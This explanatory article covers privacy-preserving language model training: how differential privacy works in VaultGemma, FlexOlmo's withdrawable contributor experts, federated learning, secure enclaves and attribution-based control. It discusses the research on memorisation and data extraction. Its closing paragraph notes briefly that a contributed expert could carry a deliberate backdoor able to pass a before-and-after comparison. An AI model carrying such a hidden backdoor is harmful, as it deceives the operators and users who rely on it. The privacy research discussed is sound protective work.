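Google repeated this step 100,000 times. Each step can reveal a little about the sequences in its batch, so accounting software adds up the privacy loss over the whole run. Random selection keeps the total down, because an average sequence took part in only about four steps and nobody outside knows which. In practice, a developer chooses ε and δ first, and the software calculates how much noise each step needs.

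Large batches help because the noise in step 4 does not grow with the number of sequences, while step 5 divides it by that number. Across VaultGemma's billion weights, the noise had a total length of about 19,400 times the clipping limit. Dividing by 518,000 sequences reduced that to less than 0.04 times the limit. With a batch of 1,000, it would have been about 19 times the limit. The average clipped gradient can never be longer than the limit, so the noise would have overwhelmed anything the model could learn. But larger batches use up privacy faster, since they include each sequence more often. McKenna and colleagues found that the gains shrink unless the developer also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

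The length of the noise vector also grows with the square root of the number of weights, which is one reason private models have to be small. McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size for a given amount of computing is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. VaultGemma's training processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, compared with about 20 per weight under the usual rule for ordinary models. By the standard formula for training computation, the same amount of computing under that rule would have trained a model with about 50 billion weights.

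### How VaultGemma performs

The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
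| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-E (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62, by always answering yes | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), Google's announcement of the model, says it is about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. That comparison is fair but slightly generous, since VaultGemma did no better than guessing on two of the seven tests and GPT-2 beat it on three.

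Factual accuracy suffers the most under differential privacy. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before any of those Wikipedia articles existed.

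VaultGemma reproduced none of the training text sampled in Google's test, while every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some at a detectable rate. Google took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Finding no matches in a million samples is still consistent with a rate of three in a million, which would be about 38,000 matches over 13 billion sequences. The test also misses short secrets. It is best understood as a check for programming errors, and the mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence that the training data is protected.

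Google's *vaultgemma-1b* describes the model as the largest open language model pre-trained with differential privacy when it was released. No larger one appears to have followed by December 2026. Progress since VaultGemma's release has mostly been in private fine-tuning.

### The unit decides what the guarantee is worth

A differential privacy guarantee protects a particular unit of data, which for VaultGemma is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google formed these sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones, so five 200-token emails could share one unit, and a 10,000-token contract would fill about ten.

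Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appeared in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appeared in many. This suits web text because facts that many people have published are rarely secret. But in the billing archive, a patient's debt might appear in 30 messages and still be private.

If a fact appears in several units, its effective ε is ε multiplied by the number of units. At ε = 2, a fact in ten sequences has an effective ε of 20, and e^20 is about 485 million. Suppose the fact is a nine-digit patient number that a model would otherwise produce one time in a billion. If the number is in one sequence, the model can produce it at most about 7.5 times in a billion. If it is in ten, the limit is 49%, which is almost no protection. The δ also grows, to about 0.8%. VaultGemma's own data is affected because Google could include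 the same document up to seven times and counted each repeat as a separate unit. For a document included seven times, the effective ε is 14, and e^14 is about 1.2 million.

A loose limit does not mean that a model will leak. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each appearing one to 50 times. They then prompted four small models with the text before each address or number and checked whether the models produced it.

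Without privacy measures, Google's Gemma 2 2B reproduced 47% of the details that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. With differential privacy at ε = 5 per training example, none of the four models reproduced any of the details, even after 50 repeats. The formal limit for 50 repeats, e^250, rules out nothing, so the noise protected the details far better than the theory guarantees. Clipping without noise was unreliable and in one model made leaks more common. The attacks were fairly simple, though, and Noor and colleagues warn that finding no leaks does not prove extraction is impossible.

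VaultGemma was one of the four. When the team fine-tuned it without differential privacy, it reproduced 46% of the details that appeared 50 times. Google's guarantee covers only the data Google used to train the model, so a hospital that fine-tunes VaultGemma on its notes needs a separate guarantee for those notes.

### Documents, people and contributors

A developer can choose a larger privacy unit, but the noise then has to hide more text at once, and the same data contains fewer units to average over.

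| Unit | What it protects in the billing archive | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | One stretch of 1,024 tokens | The loss of ability seen in VaultGemma |
| Document | A whole email or contract, if no copies remain | Removing copies, and shortening long documents or clipping each as a whole |
| Person | Everything linked to one patient or employee | Labelling whom each message concerns, and many more people or much more noise |
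| Contributor | The firm's entire archive | Nearly everything specific to the firm |

Document-level protection is practical for email because most messages fit in one sequence, but it depends heavily on removing the copies that quoted replies create.

The patient needs protection per person, which is also closest to the European Data Protection Board's test, since that test covers every individual in the data. But this protection takes much more data and computation. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would take data from about a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ arithmetic operations. At that ε, the factor e^ε is about 22,000. Only the largest platforms hold text from so many people, so an ordinary archive would have to settle for fine-tuning.

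Somebody also has to decide which person each message belongs to. The simplest choice is the sender, but that protects the clerk and not the patient, who wrote none of the emails. The billing firm could use patient account numbers instead, but that would miss the colleague with depression, and an email about three patients would count towards all three. A secret that other people repeat, as in Brown and colleagues' example, is also a problem, because the privacy guarantee covers only text that the developer has linked to the right person.

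Contributor-level protection would hide whether the firm supplied its archive at all. If 3,000 firms each contributed data to every training step of a billion-parameter model, and the noise had a standard deviation equal to the clipping limit, the noise vector would be more than ten times as long as the longest possible sum of the firms' clipped gradients. A long training run would need far more noise. Contributor-level protection is therefore unrealistic for pre-training, and it makes little commercial sense for a developer that is paying for what is distinctive about one archive.

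### Lost ability and private fine-tuning

VaultGemma's scores illustrate the most obvious objection to differential privacy, which is that it makes models perform worse. A developer that pays for an archive wants a better model, and no frontier developer would accept one that performs like GPT-2. More computing alone will not close the gap, because McKenna and colleagues found that, for a fixed ε and amount of data, it eventually stops helping.

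The best response is to pre-train an ordinary model on public text and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on private text. The model has then already learned language and general knowledge, so the private data only has to teach it a particular kind of task. Common fine-tuning methods also adjust far fewer weights, so less noise is added. Google published the software behind VaultGemma as a free library, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a way to use it to fine-tune Gemma models on a company's own data. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports better results under the same privacy guarantee from updating only selected layers of the model.

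Private fine-tuning causes a smaller loss of performance, but it still lowers accuracy. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, it cut Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at sorting news by topic from 90% to 83%, and at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 87% to 74%. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B fell from 79% to 47% on the second task. These losses are probably larger than necessary, because the team used batches of only 64 examples.

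Private fine-tuning also teaches new facts poorly. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles about recent AI products. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. With differential privacy at ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the model had learned nothing measurable about the new products, though it kept what it had learned in pre-training.

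This tradeoff is reasonable for the billing assistant. The firm wants a model that can write polite reminders and read invoices correctly without remembering who owes what. When a clerk needs a patient's balance, the assistant can retrieve it from the firm's records. Differential privacy does not cover the retrieved text, so the firm still needs access controls.

The VaultGemma team objects that private fine-tuning leaves the pre-training data exposed, and that calling the resulting model "private" creates a false sense of security. This objection is right about people whose details were on the public web. But the billing firm is responsible for its own archive, and private fine-tuning protects that archive if the base model never trained on it.

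### What the whole archive reveals

A model trained with differential privacy can still learn patterns that many units share, and learning such patterns is the purpose of training. If the clinic's discount appears on 500 invoices, protecting each document will not hide it. The same is true of how the firm prices its services, which insurers it finds difficult and how it treats patients who can't pay. These may be the most valuable secrets in the archive, though no individual's privacy depends on them.

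The firm could demand protection per contributor, but it would then be selling very little. Removing prices and client names before training, or keeping the finished model inside the firm, is more practical. Contributors should treat differential privacy as protection for the people in an archive, and rely on contracts and redaction to protect the business.

### Checking the claim

Nobody can tell from a model's weights what its ε is. The developer might have left out the noise, miscounted the steps or drawn its batches incorrectly. Brave's *Confidential-DPproof* points out that some developers might deliberately weaken the protection to get a better model, while others have bugs that are hard to detect. It proposes a cryptographic certificate that shows training was private without revealing the data or the model.

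Google has gone further with Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their users' data before sending it to Google. Google's servers can decrypt the data only inside secure hardware that runs a specific training program, and Google publishes that program in a public log before any phone uploads data. Outside experts can read the code and confirm that it adds the noise. A hospital could send notes to a developer in the same way.

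The system works in a real product, Gboard. PyTorchKR's *Google의 TEE 기반 연합 학습(FL) 외부에서 검증 가능한 차등 프라이버시로 Gboard 모델* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that training time fell from two months to three weeks and the privacy budget fell to about a third of its previous size, with no loss in typing speed. The models had at most 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. The hardware can leak information through side effects such as timing, and Google enforces its deadline for expiring the data only on a best-effort basis.

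Without such a system, a contributor can still catch a badly broken guarantee by planting random codes. Suppose the firm plants 100 codes, each in a single sequence, and compares each with 999 unused ones. If the developer's claim of ε = 2 per sequence is true, each planted code has at most about a 0.74% chance of ranking first among the 1,000, so on average fewer than one would. If 20 ranked first, the claim would very probably be false. If none did, the noise might still be too weak to protect text that appears more often than the codes.

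## FlexOlmo: keeping control of data after training

Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about the people in an archive, but it does not let the contributor withdraw the archive after training. Developers normally choose datasets before training and can do little afterwards to remove the effect of any one of them. In July 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released FlexOlmo, a language model designed to make such removal possible. Each contributor trains a separate part of the model on its own machines and hands over that part instead of the text. If the contributor withdraws, the operator deletes the part, and the rest of the model works without retraining.

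### How the parts fit together

FlexOlmo has 32 layers. In each one, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms the result. The feed-forward networks store much of a language model's knowledge. In a *mixture of experts*, every layer has several of these networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

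Many large models use this design because it saves computing, but their developers train all the experts together on all the data, so no expert corresponds to one source. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) kept only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, and the model's scores on subject exams fell by about 10 percentage points.

FlexOlmo instead gives each contributor an expert of its own. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the procedure:

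1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text and gives every contributor a copy.
2. The contributor duplicates the public model's feed-forward networks. It freezes the originals and the attention layers, and trains only the duplicates on its own text.
3. The contributor also makes a router vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that summarises its data. The vector starts as the average of numerical descriptions of 1,000 documents, and training then adjusts it.
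4. The contributor sends in the trained networks and the vector. The operator stacks the vectors to form the router and places the experts side by side.

Nobody has to train the merged model on the pooled data. The experts can be combined because each contributor trained against the same frozen public model. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step in a smaller version, the average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9. They also subtract a little from each contributed expert's routing score, because training compared it only with the public expert, not with other contributors' experts.

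### One query before and after a withdrawal

Suppose the billing firm, a hospital group and an insurer have each contributed an expert, alongside the public one. A clerk asks the assistant to draft an appeal against a refused physiotherapy claim. For each token, at each layer, the router scores the four experts by multiplying the token's representation by each expert's router vector. At the first layer, the word "claim" might score 2.6 for the billing firm's expert, 2.2 for the insurer's, 2.0 for the public one and 0.9 for the hospital group's.

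If the model uses two experts at a time, it runs the billing firm's expert and the insurer's. It turns their scores into weights (e^2.6 against e^2.2, or about 60% and 40%) and adds the two outputs in those proportions. The next layer repeats the process on the result and may use different experts.

Then the billing firm withdraws. The operator deletes the firm's expert and router vector, and the clerk asks again. At the first layer the other three scores are unchanged, so the model now uses the insurer's expert with a weight of 55% and the public one with 45%. The later layers receive different inputs, so the experts used there may change too. The clerk still gets a letter, but probably a more generic one, because nothing the model learned from the firm's past appeals contributes to it.

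The firm, not the patient, has this control. If she objects, the firm can retrain its expert without her messages. In Ai2's experiments, training an expert took 50 billion tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion for the public model and all the experts together. Granting her request therefore takes much less computation than retraining everything, but she still has to persuade the firm, and then the hospital and the insurer.

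### What Ai2 tested

Ai2 had no private data for its experiments, so it used seven stand-in collections of about 10 to 202 billion tokens each: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The experiments therefore test whether separately trained experts combine well, but not how well the method works on disorderly data such as company email.

The strongest rival method let each contributor train a complete model and then blended the models' predictions.

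| Test | Public model alone | Blended predictions | FlexOlmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 23.1 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| General knowledge | 55.9 | 59.4 | 60.4 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 73.6 | 80.7 |
| Writing poems | 47.8 | 54.4 | 62.2 |
| Scientific papers | 48.1 | 46.3 | 54.3 |
| Average of all 11 groups of tests | 42.4 | 47.6 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report a 41% improvement over the public model, but the improvement is 24% when calculated from the averages in the full test. Just over half of that gain comes from mathematics and programming, which the public model could hardly do. The blended predictions were better at programming.

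A more demanding comparison is with a model trained on pooled data. In the smaller version, with three contributed experts, FlexOlmo scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data scored 51.5, but used twice as much computing. With equal computing, and so only half the data, the ordinary model scored 46.3. Keeping the data separate therefore lowered the score by a few points at most, a loss many hospitals would accept.

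To test withdrawal, the team removed the news expert. The model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on unrelated tasks. This was an easy case, because the public model already wrote news fairly well. Removing the mathematics expert would probably have erased most of the gain in mathematics, and a developer whose product relied on one hospital's expert could lose the product if the hospital withdrew.

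### What a shared expert gives away

The contributor keeps its text but hands over weights that may have memorised some of it. To measure this, Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics collection, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of 256 tokens. They counted a document as reproduced if any continuation was at least a 90% match with the original. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents. The public model reproduced 0.1% without having trained on them, presumably because some text is predictable. A standalone model trained on the mathematics collection reproduced 1.6%.

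The 1.6% figure matters to contributors as well as the 0.7%, because anyone who holds an expert's weights can run it without the other contributors' experts and might then extract more training data than from the full mixture.

Shi and colleagues treat these rates as a probable upper limit. They reason that mathematics was their smallest collection and that its expert went over the data about three times. But their statistics list the Reddit collection at half that size, which implies about five passes. A single firm would be in a worse position, because repetition increases memorisation and the firm would have to go over its two-billion-token billing archive 25 times to match the 50 billion tokens used for each of Ai2's experts. The firm could train for less time and accept a weaker expert, or pool its text with that of similar firms, perhaps under a data trust.

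For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training the expert with differential privacy. Each contributor can choose whether to do this, but the paper's experiments did not include such an expert, so the loss of quality is unknown.

The router can also reveal private information. Shi and colleagues propose an optional last step in which each contributor picks public documents that resemble its private ones, and the operator uses them to tune the router. The list of chosen documents can itself be revealing, because the private data determines which documents go on it. If a clinic's list were full of articles about HIV, anyone who saw it could guess what the clinic treats. Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026), in *MetaMoE*, improve on this step by choosing more varied documents, but their claim that a list of public documents carries no private information is too strong.

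Users of the model face a related risk. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) found that a record of which experts handled a passage can reveal nearly as much as the passage itself. *Characterizing Recoverable Expert-Utilization Signatures in Fine-Tuned Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that patterns of expert use can also act as a fingerprint of the training data. An operator should guard its routing logs as carefully as users' queries.

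### What withdrawal does not undo

In the basic FlexOlmo design, an operator can completely remove a contributor's text from its copy of the model by deleting the weights trained on that text, because no others were. Unlearning cannot guarantee complete removal. But deleting the weights from one copy does not remove them from other copies.

Ai2 published FlexOlmo's weights, and researchers at the University of Southern Denmark have since made compressed versions of six of its experts. If the news expert had come from a real newspaper that later withdrew, Ai2 could take down its own file, but the downloaded copies and compressed versions would still exist. A contributor that wants to be able to withdraw should therefore license its expert to named operators and forbid publication.

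Withdrawal also does not remove the model's past answers. The appeal letters have gone to insurers, and copies remain in logs and clerks' files. If the developer has trained another model on those answers, that model keeps some of what it learned from the firm's expert even after the expert is deleted. The licence could forbid such training or require the developer to delete any model derived from the expert. The Federal Trade Commission used similar wording in its order against Rite Aid.

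Training after the merge complicates withdrawal. The optional router step adjusts all the vectors together, so a strict withdrawal requires repeating it without the departed contributor. This takes little compute, since the step uses 5 billion tokens. The further training that turns the merged model into an assistant is harder to undo, because it can change every part of the model.

In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to do that further training separately too. Freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, worked badly, probably because following instructions and using tools require changes to attention as well as new knowledge. They instead let each expert's copy of the shared layers change and averaged the copies at the end. The merged model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything at once.

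The method is designed for developers updating their own models, and it gives outside contributors less control than FlexOlmo does. The averaged layers contain a little of every expert's training, so deleting one expert doesn't remove all of its influence. The operator could recompute the average without that expert, but only if it had kept every contributor's copy of those layers. Contributors would also have to share some of their data, because the method trains the router on a sample of all the experts' data.

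### Cost, and who uses it

A medium-sized organisation could supply the computing needed to train an expert. Ai2 trained the public model on 512 Nvidia H100 chips for three days. Training an expert takes a twentieth as many tokens, so a contributor with eight H100s would need about ten days at the same speed per chip.

The operator has the bigger problem, because it has to keep every expert in memory, including those a given query does not use. Each expert adds about 4.3 billion weights, so a hundred contributors would bring the model to more than 430 billion. Running several experts for each token also takes more computing. In another of Ai2's tests, a version with three experts scored 52.8, against 49.8 for an ordinary model trained with the same amount of computing, but it needed 2.5 times as much computing to answer.

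*FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the memory needed by replacing the contributed experts with adapters, which store a compact approximation of how each expert differs from the public one. Its best version had 10.75 billion weights, compared with 33.27 billion for the full-size mixture, and scored slightly higher, at 47.18 against 45.46. With adapters of the same size, a model with a hundred contributors would need roughly 65 billion weights. Subjects that require reasoning, such as mathematics, needed larger adapters than subjects that mostly require facts.

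The team belongs to Danish Foundation Models, a project to build language models for Danish. Hospitals, universities and public bodies stand to benefit most from such models, but they often hold data they cannot share. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the project bases its own design on FlexOlmo. This is the most serious outside interest so far, but the published experiments compress Ai2's existing experts and use no hospital records.

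No frontier developer is known to run a model built from experts that outside contributors trained. One obstacle is that every contributor needs a copy of the base model to train against, and frontier developers do not share the weights of their best models. Another may be quality, since Wang and colleagues argue that dividing the data into fixed domains in advance limits a model's performance. In their model, EMO, groups of experts form around subjects during training, and performance drops by only about one percentage point when users keep a quarter of the experts. But the developer trains EMO on pooled data, and no contributor has an expert of their own to withdraw.

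The closest work involving a frontier laboratory is *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors at Anthropic. It describes models of up to 5 billion weights trained with removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Its purpose differs from FlexOlmo's in that a developer could use the modules to control users' access, for example by serving the virology module only to trusted users.

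In one experiment on children's stories, removing the module for a category of story left the model only as good at that category as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. The figure for a model that had never trained on the category was 65%, so removal worked about as well as leaving the data out. However, the developer holds all the data and decides which modules to remove. Some of what the model learns from a restricted subject also goes into the shared weights by design, which is acceptable for limiting a skill but not for honouring a contributor's decision to withdraw data. Roland and colleagues used the programming language Lisp to stand in for a company's private code, so the method could extend to data from contributors.

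### Federated learning, protected hardware and retrieval

*Federated learning* is an older way to train a model without collecting the data. A server sends the current model to every contributor. Each contributor trains it briefly on its own text and returns the changes, which the server averages before starting another round. Google has used a form of this for its phone keyboard.

Federated learning requires contributors to work in step and exchange model weights repeatedly. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand rounds would mean 14 terabytes in each direction for every contributor. A FlexOlmo contributor uploads about 9 gigabytes once. *Server-Side Sparse Assignment for Federated Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports much less communication with similar accuracy by sending each participant only some of the experts. The changes that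 contributors return can also leak their data. Above all, averaging blends everyone's contributions in the same weights, so a contributor who stops taking part cannot remove what the model has already learned from their data.

*Protected hardware*, also called a secure enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts data so that no one outside it, including the machine's owner, can read it. Through a process called attestation, the chip can produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running. The billing firm could check this statement before releasing the key to its encrypted archive. Trask and Strahm point out that Nvidia's H100 chips already support this.

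An enclave protects the text during training but doesn't limit what the finished model memorizes, so it is most useful combined with other methods. It would remove one obstacle to FlexOlmo, because contributors could train against a frontier developer's encrypted base model without being able to copy it. It could also make withdrawal more dependable. If the firm's expert ran only inside enclaves and the firm held the key, the firm could withdraw by refusing to renew the key.

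Retrieval is the easiest of the three to withdraw from, because the text stays with its owner, who can stop answering requests. But someone who asks enough questions can copy much of the archive. Retrieval also supplies facts better than skills, because a model that looks up past appeals gets no practice in writing them.

### Permission for each prediction

*Attribution-based control* would go further than withdrawal. Trask and Strahm require that it let data owners control which specific predictions their data contributes to, and let users control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. An owner could be paid each time its data contributes to a prediction, much as musicians earn royalties.

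OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* attributes the scarcity to two features of current AI. The first is copying, since an owner who hands over data loses control of it. The second is that training adds the effects of all the data into the same weights, and a sum does not show what went into it, just as 7 could be 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. OpenMined proposes keeping common knowledge, such as grammar, in shared weights and storing what is specific to each source separately, in experts or searchable databases.

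In the billing example, the firm would run a server holding its expert or its archive. Each request would include who was asking and why. The firm's rules might allow a clinic's staff to use the archive to draft appeals, but refuse an insurer that wanted to predict which clinics give up after one rejection. If the rules allowed the request, the server would compute its share of the answer. Otherwise, the model would answer without it.

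Trask and Strahm also want to encrypt queries so that data owners cannot read them. That protects the clerk but makes it harder for owners to judge which queries to refuse. The rules would have to run inside an enclave, which could check the query without showing it to the firm. The rules would also be hard to write, because an insurer's question about appeals can be worded just like a clinic's, so much would depend on verifying who is asking.

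Keeping experts on their owners' servers would also make the model slow. FlexOlmo's router chooses experts at every layer, so one token could need 32 trips across the network, one after another. At 20 milliseconds a trip, a 200-token answer would take about two minutes. To avoid this delay, the experts would have to run together in one data centre, in enclaves whose keys the owners held. Retrieval needs only one or two trips per question, so it is a more practical way to control data over a network.

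Nobody is known to have built the whole system. Trask and Strahm write that its components exist and are "waiting to be assembled", and they want DARPA, the American defence research agency, to fund a prototype. OpenMined is more cautious and lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from what is specific to a source, that it can divide the specific part by owner, and that the parts from different owners combine efficiently. FlexOlmo is good evidence for the last two with a few large contributors, but it provides little evidence about thousands of small ones.

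The evidence on quality is mixed. OpenMined points to RETRO, a 2022 model that reads from a database and matched GPT-3 with about a twenty-fifth of the weights. Several of OpenMined's other examples come from recognising handwritten digits, where federated training across contributors with dissimilar data cut accuracy from 98.69% to 96.29%. Results on such a simple task are weak evidence about language models.

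Trask and Strahm compare the privacy technology's overhead to that of HTTPS, the encryption that websites use. The comparison is believable for enclaves, but Trask and Strahm also rely on homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it and is typically orders of magnitude slower.

Neither the firm nor the operator can fully check the other. The firm cannot tell from an assistant's answers whether the operator has deleted the firm's expert. Attestation can show which program is running on a particular chip, but it cannot rule out other copies of the expert unless the expert has never left protected hardware unencrypted. The operator cannot inspect the text an expert was trained on, which might be worthless or contain a deliberate backdoor. OpenMined proposes cryptographic signatures to prove where documents came from, but a signature does not make a document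 accurate. The best protection for the operator, as for the contributor, is that an expert can be removed. The operator can compare the model's answers with and without the expert and drop it if the answers get worse, although a well-hidden backdoor could pass that test.
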